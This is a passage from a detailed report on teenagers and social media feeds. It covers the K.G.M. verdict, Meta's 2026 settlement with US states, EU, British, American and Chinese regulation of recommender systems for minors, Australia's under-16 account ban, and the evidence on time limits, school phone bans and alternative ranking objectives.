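The K.G.M. verdict does not settle the scientific dispute. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the main cause. The jury could therefore accept everything Meta said about K.G.M.'s home life and still find against the company. Jurors also only had to find the claim more likely true than not.

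Someone harmed by an app could have a sound complaint even if a perfect trial found no average effect, because benefits to some users can offset harms to others.

An average harm, on the other hand, does not show who was harmed. Braghieri and colleagues equated the effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges to a rise in depression from 25% to 27% of students. If Facebook prevented no cases, then 2 of every 27 depressed students, or about 7%, would not have been depressed without it. In general, if an exposure multiplies a risk by R, the share of cases that would not otherwise have happened is

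(R − 1) / R

This is more than half only if R is above 2. For Facebook at colleges, R was 27/25, or 1.08. A depressed student who had only this study to show a jury should lose, even if every number in it were right. To win, she would need evidence about herself, such as when her symptoms began, what she did on the app at night and what happened when she stopped. Jurors in Los Angeles heard weeks of evidence about one woman, far more than a survey collects about anyone, but they could not observe how she would have grown up without Instagram.

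The jury's verdict concerned the design or operation of each app as a whole. Jurors did not have to separate the ranking from the rest of the app, so the verdict adds little support for the claim that recommendation algorithms in particular cause harm. K.G.M. was also not a typical user, since lawyers and judges select early test cases and plaintiffs' lawyers represent people who say they were harmed. The verdict could therefore be right even if a population study found no average effect, and more verdicts like it would not show how many teenagers the apps harm.

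### The settlement between Meta and the states

The largest case ended in a settlement before a verdict. A trial of claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. According to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), the trial also included claims by 29 states that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. Eight days later, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

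PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the agreement clause by clause. Its main terms for users under 18 are:

| Feature | Default | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | Only a parent can loosen the limit |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Only a parent can lift the block |
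| School hours | No push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in term | A parent can adjust the hours |
| Pauses | After 15 minutes without a break, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day | Meta can redesign them |
| Home feed | Personalised | A teenager can switch to a non-personalised feed, and a parent can require it |
| Autoplay | On | A teenager can turn it off, and a parent can keep it off |
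| Like counts | Hidden on everyone's posts | Only a parent can reveal them |

The two-hour limit excludes messaging and videos that last at least 22 minutes, so it applies mainly to short videos and posts. When a teenager reaches it, Meta must not suggest that she switch to its other app or to a long video. The limit covers the combined time on her linked accounts, and Meta must also look for unlinked accounts that appear to be hers. Most teenagers will probably never reach the limit. Ofcom found that British 15- to 17-year-olds who used Instagram averaged 42 minutes a day on it.

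The non-personalised feed shows posts from accounts the teenager follows, newest first. Meta must offer it within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta may not preselect either answer. It must have the feed option and the pauses ready by late December 2026. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office gives a timeline of four to six months for the account protections as a whole, so some may not arrive until late February 2027.

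Within a year, Meta must also use age checks to sort all its users in these states into under-13s, teenagers and adults. If it uses commercially available methods, they may misclassify as adults no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. The limits are looser at first for methods Meta builds itself. Users get a teenager's restrictions if Meta has not assessed their age within 14 days of their opening an account.

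An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta (2026) also promises an independent research foundation and will share data with it from users who consent. Most terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last five. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt similar rules, those two measures will instead last ten years and tighten to one hour a day on each app and no access from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

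### How much money, and has a court approved it?

Reports give the total as either $17.1 billion or $18 billion, mainly because Texas settled separately. The agreement with the 47 states is worth up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. Meta's announcement uses the larger figure and lists Texas among the participating states.

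PPC Land adds up the payments in the agreement to $17.2 billion, or $17.1 billion without the $75 million for the states' legal costs. Both totals include $459 million for an unrelated dispute over Facebook data that reached the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. The guaranteed part is about $12.2 billion, payable over ten years. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) gives the same minimum. Jackson puts the cost at about three months of Meta's profit.

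The remaining $5 billion or so depends on Meta's competitors. Meta, whose figure includes Texas, puts this part at about $5.3 billion and says it will pay only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching amount. The agreement also requires Snap to adopt the restrictions, but it requires payments only from companies with annual profits above $10 billion, which presumably exempts Snap from paying. If these conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

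Neither YouTube nor TikTok has an obvious reason to pay $5.3 billion voluntarily, so the states would probably have to get it through court rulings or further settlements. Massachusetts and Minnesota are already suing TikTok, and in March 2026 a Minnesota court refused to dismiss the state's case.

Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal on 26 August 2026, the day the parties filed it. She signed it as a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. Some accounts still call it a proposal because the attorneys general announced it that day as "subject to court approval". States that had sued in their own courts, such as Massachusetts, needed a separate judgment there, and no state receives its guaranteed payments until its own judgment is entered. Individuals and school districts can continue their cases.

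### Objections to the settlement

Some critics object that the states used an agreement to get restrictions that the First Amendment might have prevented them from imposing by law. A two-hour limit cuts a sixteen-year-old off from news and political posts as well as dance videos. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that because Meta consented, these constitutional questions are largely closed, and that even users who lose access may have no way to challenge the deal. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families, said that "private parties can do what they want."

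That is a good answer for Meta, which could have introduced the same limit years ago. It is a weaker answer for teenagers, who agreed to nothing, and attorneys general are not private parties. The restriction is milder because it exempts messages and lets parents lift the limit. Ruane also worries that Meta's duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead to censorship of posts about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

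To identify teenagers, Meta must assess adults too, and Ruane expects much more data collection about everyone. Users will not have to submit government identification, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, and the settlement requires Meta to delete data it collected only for age checks once it no longer needs them. The checks could also miss many teenagers even if they meet their targets. At the 10% limit, 100 of every 1,000 users aged 16 and 17 would pass as adults and lose the default protections.

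Other critics think the settlement requires too little of Meta. Jennifer King of Stanford University notes that it leaves infinite scroll in place, and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law thinks it relies too heavily on parents (both quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). A girl whose parents never open the settings will keep her personalised feed and autoplay unless she changes them herself.

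Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that the optional feed was "a major missed opportunity", because few people change default settings and the option covers only the home feed. She would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people their recommendations draw on. The regular reminders partly address her concern about defaults, but they don't help a teenager who mainly scrolls through Reels. The settlement changes the ranking itself very little, even though the case was about features that encourage compulsive use.

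A court can enforce a consent judgment, so Meta's compliance is easier to police than it would be with a voluntary promise. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, so parents are unlikely to see how often the age checks fail or how many teenagers get around the two-hour limit.

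## What do regulators and legislators require of feeds shown to minors?

Meta's settlement binds one company in one country. The European Union, Britain and China have general laws on how platforms may design and rank feeds for minors. Several American states have passed their own, but courts have blocked parts of them. Legislators mostly use four techniques, often together. They set default settings for minors, ban particular features, require a parent's consent, or make companies assess and reduce the risks of their feeds.

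### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat. Article 34 requires the companies that run these services to assess, at least once a year, whether the services pose serious risks to minors or to users' mental wellbeing, and whether their recommender systems add to those risks. Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

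Under Article 38, they must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. A TikTok user who chooses it sees videos popular locally and worldwide. But a teenager has to find the setting herself, because the law doesn't require it to be the default.

Article 28 also covers smaller platforms, apart from the very smallest firms, and requires "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for minors. Because that wording is vague, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines advise platforms to give more weight to what minors say they want than to how they behave, and to turn off autoplay and similar features by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute highlights the advice that when a minor tells an app she has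 seen enough of something, this should have a "lasting impact" on her feed. Platforms do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission refers to them when judging whether a platform complies with the law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*.

### Three sets of findings against TikTok

The European Commission began investigating TikTok in 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. In February it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". It considered TikTok's screen-time limits insufficient and suggested changing the app's basic design. A TikTok spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design'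 a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

The July findings concerned the privacy of minors' accounts, not the feed. The Commission said that 13- to 15-year-olds could easily make their accounts public, and that strangers could find even private accounts through other users' follower lists. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* that TikTok responded more mildly this time, promising to "continue to engage constructively".

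In November the Commission turned to how TikTok's feed ranks content. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the app recommends more and more of whatever a user responds to, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*) that they knew of no earlier case anywhere of a regulator directly challenging a major platform's engagement-based ranking.

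Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Because such videos are allowed, and a single one may be harmless, removing banned content more efficiently would not solve the problem the Commission describes. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, the investigators analysed internal documents and about 20,000 videos. They concluded that TikTok's methods of varying the feed do not work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

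The basic mechanism agrees with the findings of independent audits. But the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders cannot judge how well those 20,000 videos represent a typical teenager's feed. TikTok rejected these findings too, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of on signals such as viewing time. This would be a big change because viewing time is the main signal TikTok learns from. In the earlier invented example, a video of an argument in a car park ranked above one of a school concert once viewing time had enough weight. If viewing time were ignored but likes and shares still counted, the concert video would rank higher, with 4.0 points to 0.9.

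All three sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which took a year or more in earlier cases. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue but reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

### How TikTok graded itself

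The November case also shows how a law based on risk assessment can go wrong. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the assessment TikTok filed in 2025. TikTok acknowledged that repeated videos on one theme, which it calls "Concentrated Content", could harm wellbeing even if each video followed the rules. It then placed this risk in a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and social comparison, and rated the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

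TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to avoid showing similar videos in a row. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it allows. It cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the remaining risk was only medium. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, so the removal figures cannot show whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme. TikTok also reported how many people used its control tools, but not whether the tools changed what they saw.

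TikTok may have much better evidence. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report that TikTok made design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how well the changes work. Regulators should ask for this kind of result under Article 34.

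### Meta, and two proposed laws

The Commission is pursuing Meta on similar grounds. On 10 July 2026 it issued preliminary findings that the design of Instagram and Facebook is addictive. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros.

In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would turn parts of the 2025 guidelines into binding rules. Most of the text concerns design, though news coverage concentrated on its minimum age of 15 for opening an account. Article 9 would bar social media and video platforms from operating in ways likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds "without meaningful breaks", and notifications designed to pull minors back.

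According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, Article 10 of the act would require companies to give "primary weight" to minors' stated preferences when ranking content, and to turn off by default any recommendations driven by engagement signals such as viewing time. Companies could not use data from outside the service, and would have to evaluate their systems by measures of quality, safety and mental health. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired the rule on engagement signals.

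These protections would apply to all users unless the platform had established that they were over 18, so adults who wanted the usual feed would have to pass some form of age check. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the proposal regulates design and includes little about content because national governments have traditionally judged what is suitable for children, while the EU can regulate the design of services as part of its single market. Dreyer also notes that the proposal doesn't cover messaging services, although much unwanted contact with minors happens there.

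The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would protect adults as well. Companies would have to give consumers effective controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that this still leaves too much of the work to users. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) states that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is binding yet, because both need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

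### Britain: data protection and online safety

Britain regulates children's feeds through two laws with separate regulators. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued the Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies have had to take into account since September 2021. Under the code, services that children are likely to use should switch profiling off by default, unless they can show a compelling reason to leave it on, and should protect children from any harmful effects of profiling. A company whose whole product is a personalised feed will naturally argue that it has such a reason.

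In 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for handling the data of children under 13 without parental consent, mostly before the code existed. In March 2025 it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the personal data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos.

The Online Safety Act 2023 focuses on content. Ofcom enforces the Act, and Ofcom's codes for protecting children took effect in July 2025. Services whose recommender systems pose a significant risk must keep pornography and anything that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They must give less prominence to material such as bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts. Large services must also let children say they don't want to see something, and take this into account in later recommendations.

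A company can use other methods if it can show they protect children as well as Ofcom's. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom issued its first fines under the Act in 2025. They went to much smaller services for failing to answer requests for information or to check visitors' ages on pornography sites, and none concerned how a large platform ranks videos.

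The British rules would do more to protect a girl from videos promoting anorexia than from seeing forty permitted clips about healthy eating in an evening. The Commission's case against TikTok concerns this second kind of harm.

### American laws on "addictive feeds"

New York and California rely on parental consent. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from giving anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees. The term covers roughly any feed that uses information about a person or their device to select or order users' posts, whether or not the feed is addictive. Minors without consent can still see posts from accounts they follow, search for things and read private messages. Platforms also need parental consent to send minors notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m.

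New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, including ways to check ages and obtain consent. The law's restrictions take effect 180 days after the rules become final.

California's SB 976 (2024) defines an addictive feed in much the same way. The law first applied only to users a company knew to be minors. From 1 January 2027, the law as enacted requires companies to treat users as minors unless they have reasonably determined otherwise. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law under the First Amendment.

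The dispute depends on whether a ranked feed is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about laws in Texas and Florida, the Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, as a newspaper editor does. But the majority said it was not deciding whether this applies to feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". A feed that only predicts what will keep a minor watching may therefore have less First Amendment protection than one that reflects the company's view of what is worth seeing. Real feeds do both, since the software that predicts viewing time also removes or demotes posts the company disapproves of.

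In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, let most of SB 976 stand for the time being. It held that judges would have to examine how each company's algorithm works, and that a trade association could not establish this for its members. Meta, Google and TikTok each filed their own challenge that November.

The Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because the rule restricted a particular kind of content. However, Meta agreed to hide them in its 2026 settlement with the states.

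The best-known bill in Congress is the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate's version would require platforms to take reasonable care that their design features do not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use, and to let minors opt out of personalised recommendations. Supporters see this duty of care as one that any manufacturer ordinarily has. Critics fear that companies would remove lawful posts about depression or sexuality to avoid being sued. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025. A House version from December 2025 replaced the duty of care with a narrower duty to maintain reasonable policies against listed harms, and would have overridden many state laws.

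### China's algorithm rules and minor mode

China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Companies must let every user turn off personalised recommendations, and must not use algorithms to lead minors into internet addiction or to show them content that could encourage unsafe behaviour. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so the government can use them for political control over what people see.

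Since January 2024, a separate regulation has required the main types of app to offer a minor mode, with limits on time, content and features. In a 2023 draft, the internet regulator proposed daily limits of 40 minutes for under-8s, one hour for ages 8 to 15 and two hours for ages 16 and 17. It also proposed blocking use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless a parent allowed it. The final guidelines, from November 2024, aim to make the phone, the app store and the apps switch to minor mode together, whereas parents previously had to set up each app separately.

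Someone has to turn minor mode on. Zhou and colleagues found no harmful videos in it, but most of the teenagers they surveyed did not use it. The ban on promoting addiction also covers the ordinary feed, but it doesn't define how much viewing an algorithm may encourage.

### The four techniques compared

The techniques have quite different effects on, for example, a fifteen-year-old whose feed has filled with permitted dieting videos.

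| Technique | Example | What would change for her |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | The company must study such sequences and find an effective way to interrupt them |
| Default settings | Proposed KIDS Act, Article 10 | Her viewing time stops shaping her feed unless the setting is changed |
| Ban on a feature | Proposed KIDS Act, Article 9 | The feed has to include real breaks, but it can still consist of dieting videos |
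| Parental consent | New York's SAFE for Kids Act | She sees posts from accounts she follows, unless a parent accepts the usual feed |

Risk assessment is the only one of these requirements that can address a harm legislators did not foresee, but it is slow. The Commission took about two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on TikTok's rabbit holes, and during that time TikTok assessed its own safeguards. An inspector can check compliance with an autoplay ban in a minute by opening the app, but companies will argue over the ban's wording. TikTok users already swipe to reach the next video, so a company could say that a video that starts after a swipe is not autoplay.

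Default settings suit families who never open the settings, and other families can still change them. Parental consent is cruder, because a parent in New York who agrees to the usual feed gives up the law's main protection all at once. Parents may well agree because their child wants the same app as friends have. Consent laws also require companies to check adults' ages, as Meta's settlement does, and to establish who is a parent.

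American courts may prevent legislators from copying the European approach. California's 2022 version of the British design code required companies to report on the risk that children would see harmful content. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept that requirement blocked, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment by making companies give opinions on controversial speech and pressing them to censor it. A required risk assessment limited to autoplay and notifications might survive, but it would not cover content such as dieting videos.

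## Which remedies have been shown to help?

Because a law can take effect without changing much for teenagers, researchers have to check whether a remedy changes what teenagers do, and then whether that improves their sleep, schoolwork or mood. Some remedies restrict who can have an account, some limit how long or where people can scroll, and a few change what the ranking is designed to optimize. Governments have moved fastest on age limits, and Australia was the first country to impose one nationally.

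### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, a law has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The country's online-safety regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies that break it can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

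The law applies to accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch whatever a platform shows to people who are not logged in. It doesn't regulate how platforms rank content. If she has no account, the platform has less of her history to personalise her feed with, but she also loses any parental controls attached to an account.

Platforms soon restricted access to 4.7 million accounts, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. A survey of children is a better guide than this count, because one child may have several accounts or open another. For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 just before the law took effect, and about a quarter of them again in March and April. The results compare the answers of the 803 who took part both times and were still under 16.

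| Platform | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it in past four weeks, before | Used it in past four weeks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

After the law, account ownership fell by a fifth, but use fell by only a twentieth. The share of children who used TikTok without an account of their own rose from about 8% to 13%. Of every 100 children, 13 had an account before the law but not afterwards, and 10 of those 13 kept using the platforms without one. About three in five children used social media every day, the same as before the law.

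Children who still had an account could give more than one reason. Half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Fewer had help from a parent (10.9%) or used a VPN to hide their location (7.4%). eSafety mainly blames the platforms, and its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes companies letting children repeat an age check until they passed. But children can also enter a false age themselves, and they may try harder to get around stricter checks.

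### Why three months cannot settle the effect on mental health

Sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing did not change measurably between the two surveys. When asked, 65.4% of children said the law had had no impact on them, 19.9% reported a negative impact and 11.5% a positive one. Before the law took effect, 43.8% had expected a negative impact.

This is poor evidence about whether leaving social media helps, because few of the children left. If losing an account improved a child's mental health by 0.2 SD, and 10 children in 100 lost theirs, the average for all 100 would rise by 0.02 SD. By a rough calculation, a survey of this size could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.1 SD. The evaluation also had no comparison group, since the law applied to every child under 16 at once. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second did not, which may be why children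 reported doing more homework in the second.

One result suggests how a national limit could achieve more than a single family can. The share of children who agreed that those without social media are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If that continues, a girl will lose less by staying off TikTok, and the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among American students will weaken. But at this stage, publicity around the law could explain the change equally well.

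An independent study reached a similar conclusion about use, though with much less certainty than its headline suggests. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be alike apart from the law, so a sudden jump in daily use at the 16th birthday would reveal its effect. They found no clear jump, but the main comparison relied on only 49 teenagers below the cut-off and 38 above it. Its margin of error ran from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83, so the study can't rule out a large effect in either direction. Some of those above the cut-off had also turned 16 after the law began, so they may have lost accounts too.

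The simpler figures in the same study look more favourable. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If use would have risen as much in the younger group as in the older one without the law, the law reduced the younger group's daily use by about 17 percentage points. However, some of the older group had just become old enough to hold accounts legally, which could have raised their use. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use hardly changed.

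For *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 young Australians in the weeks before the country's social media ban. Only a quarter of the social media users intended to stop. Those who had started younger reported more anxiety and depression, which is consistent with the case for delaying access, but troubled homes could lead to both early accounts and anxiety.

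Better evidence is coming. Barnes and colleagues planned a second follow-up for December 2026, and *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-wave study that will also test thinking skills. eSafety plans to track some children's phone use and link survey answers to school tests and medical records, with a final report in early 2028 (*Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation*, 2026). Enforcement may change before then. Stanciuc's *Social media ban* (2026) reported in October that Australia was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. In November the country's highest court heard challenges to the law itself (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

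Other governments are acting before these results are available. Britain announced in June 2026 that it would stop platforms from offering services to under-16s, and plans to begin in 2027. The French National Assembly has passed an age limit of 15, as the EU's proposed KIDS Act would. Barnes and colleagues list Denmark, Malaysia, Poland, Slovenia and Spain among the countries considering similar laws, and Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye.

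Age checks can have a large effect when companies apply them. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to pornography sites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after checks became compulsory. Some of that apparent fall is probably due to VPNs, since subscriptions surged and a visitor using one appears to be abroad. The effect on social media may also be smaller, because teenagers have less reason to give up an app their friends use than a site they visit alone.

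### Time limits and pauses

In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, but they could enter a passcode to continue. In TikTok's tests, the tool reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that Allyn and colleagues reported for NPR. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The company planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust.

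Limits work better for people who want them. The adults in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues set their own limits and cut their use by 16%, more than ten times the proportional fall in TikTok's test. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 people who had installed an app that makes them wait a few seconds before opening other apps. They decided not to go ahead 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first. In a second experiment, giving people the option to back out helped, but a message urging them to reflect did not.

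A few trials have tested whether limits also improve mood. Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, asked some of 143 American undergraduates to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each per day. After three weeks they were less lonely than students who used the apps as usual, and those who had started with more symptoms of depression improved. The trial was small, and the students knew what it was testing. Later reviews of such trials also found modest average benefits, mostly in volunteers in their twenties.

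These results may not carry over to a limit that teenagers did not ask for. If they can dismiss it themselves, they have to resist the app when they most want to continue. If only a parent can lift it, as under Meta's settlement with the American states, the decision moves to someone who is not using the app at the time. Such a limit also protects the teenagers, probably a majority, whose parents never open the settings. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used the company's supervision tools, when it had about 20 million teenage users in the country.

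No published trial has compared the two kinds of limit in teenagers, and compulsory limits can also fail. From 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues examined about seven billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data did not identify minors, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children. Children may also have played on adults' accounts. The Bradford trial, which caps time on pupils' own phones, should show whether an enforced limit reduces total use and anxiety.

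### Phone bans in schools

Researchers have tested school phone bans more thoroughly, and the results are better for grades than for mental health. Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025), in *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at colleges in India. Where staff collected phones before class, grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations, and weaker students gained most. Overall wellbeing did not change significantly. Because the participants were college students, the trial is weaker evidence about thirteen-year-olds.

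Evidence on younger pupils comes from natural experiments. In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a large Florida district, comparing schools where pupils had used their phones a lot before a ban with schools where they had used them less. Test scores improved in the second year and unexcused absences fell. But suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black pupils, as schools punished pupils for breaking the ban.

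*Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) compares Norwegian schools that introduced bans in different years. After a ban, girls' visits to specialists for psychological problems fell by about 60%, their grades rose and bullying declined. An effect that large is hard to believe when adults who left Instagram or Facebook gained only 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. A ban that covers all of a girl's classmates could well help her more than quitting on her own, but other researchers should replicate the result before governments rely on it.

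*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 English schools that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them. Mental wellbeing was about the same in both groups. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent roughly 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total daily use was no lower. The study compared the schools at only one time, so it could have missed a benefit if schools with more troubled pupils were more likely to restrict phones.

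The English result also explains why we can learn so little about recommender systems from school phone bans. A ban removes messages, games and cameras along with TikTok, but only during the school day, and it doesn't change the feeds students scroll at home. If grades rise, the likely reason is that students aren't looking at their phones in class, which would help even if every app showed the newest posts first.

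### Changing what the ranking aims for

In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, proposes that platforms rank content by its long-term value to users, meaning what people would want from a feed on reflection. It recommends making this the default for minors. It also asks companies to keep randomly chosen users on different designs for long periods and publish the results. These experiments would provide much of the evidence that outside researchers lack.

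A company can apply this idea by asking a small sample of users whether a video was worth their time, training a model to predict everyone else's answers, and adding the prediction to the video's score. In the earlier invented example, the car park argument scored 5.9 and the school concert 5.6 once watch time counted for more. Suppose a "yes" is worth 2 points, and the model predicts a 60% chance that the girl would say yes to the concert and a 20% chance for the argument. The concert now scores 5.6 + 2 × 0.6 = 6.8, and the argument 5.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.3. The company still uses its engagement signals, but the girl's predicted answer counts enough to put the concert first.

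The method depends on survey answers, which are scarce. Someone who watches 90 videos a day might rate one of them, so the model has to predict the other ratings, partly from the behaviour it is meant to correct. A company that uses surveys, as YouTube does, can also give the answers so little weight that they hardly affect its recommendations.

Letting users correct the feed directly is simpler, but the existing buttons are weak. In a study for the Mozilla Foundation, *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) analysed the YouTube recommendations of more than 20,000 volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" only 11%. YouTube's buttons may have improved since, but the European Commission made a similar complaint about TikTok's in November 2026.

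Companies have reason to fear that remedies will reduce use of their platforms. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), the New York Times reported that Facebook had trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world" and moved them down the feed. People saw fewer such posts, but they also opened the app less often. Facebook then adopted a milder version that did not reduce visits. Replacing ranking with time order reduced use far more, cutting the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram by about a fifth in the 2020 experiment.

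Short tests may exaggerate the loss, however, because early results can reverse, as they did in Facebook's notification experiment. A better ranking objective could eventually make up the loss if people come to trust the feed, but companies that judge a change after a week or two would not see the recovery.

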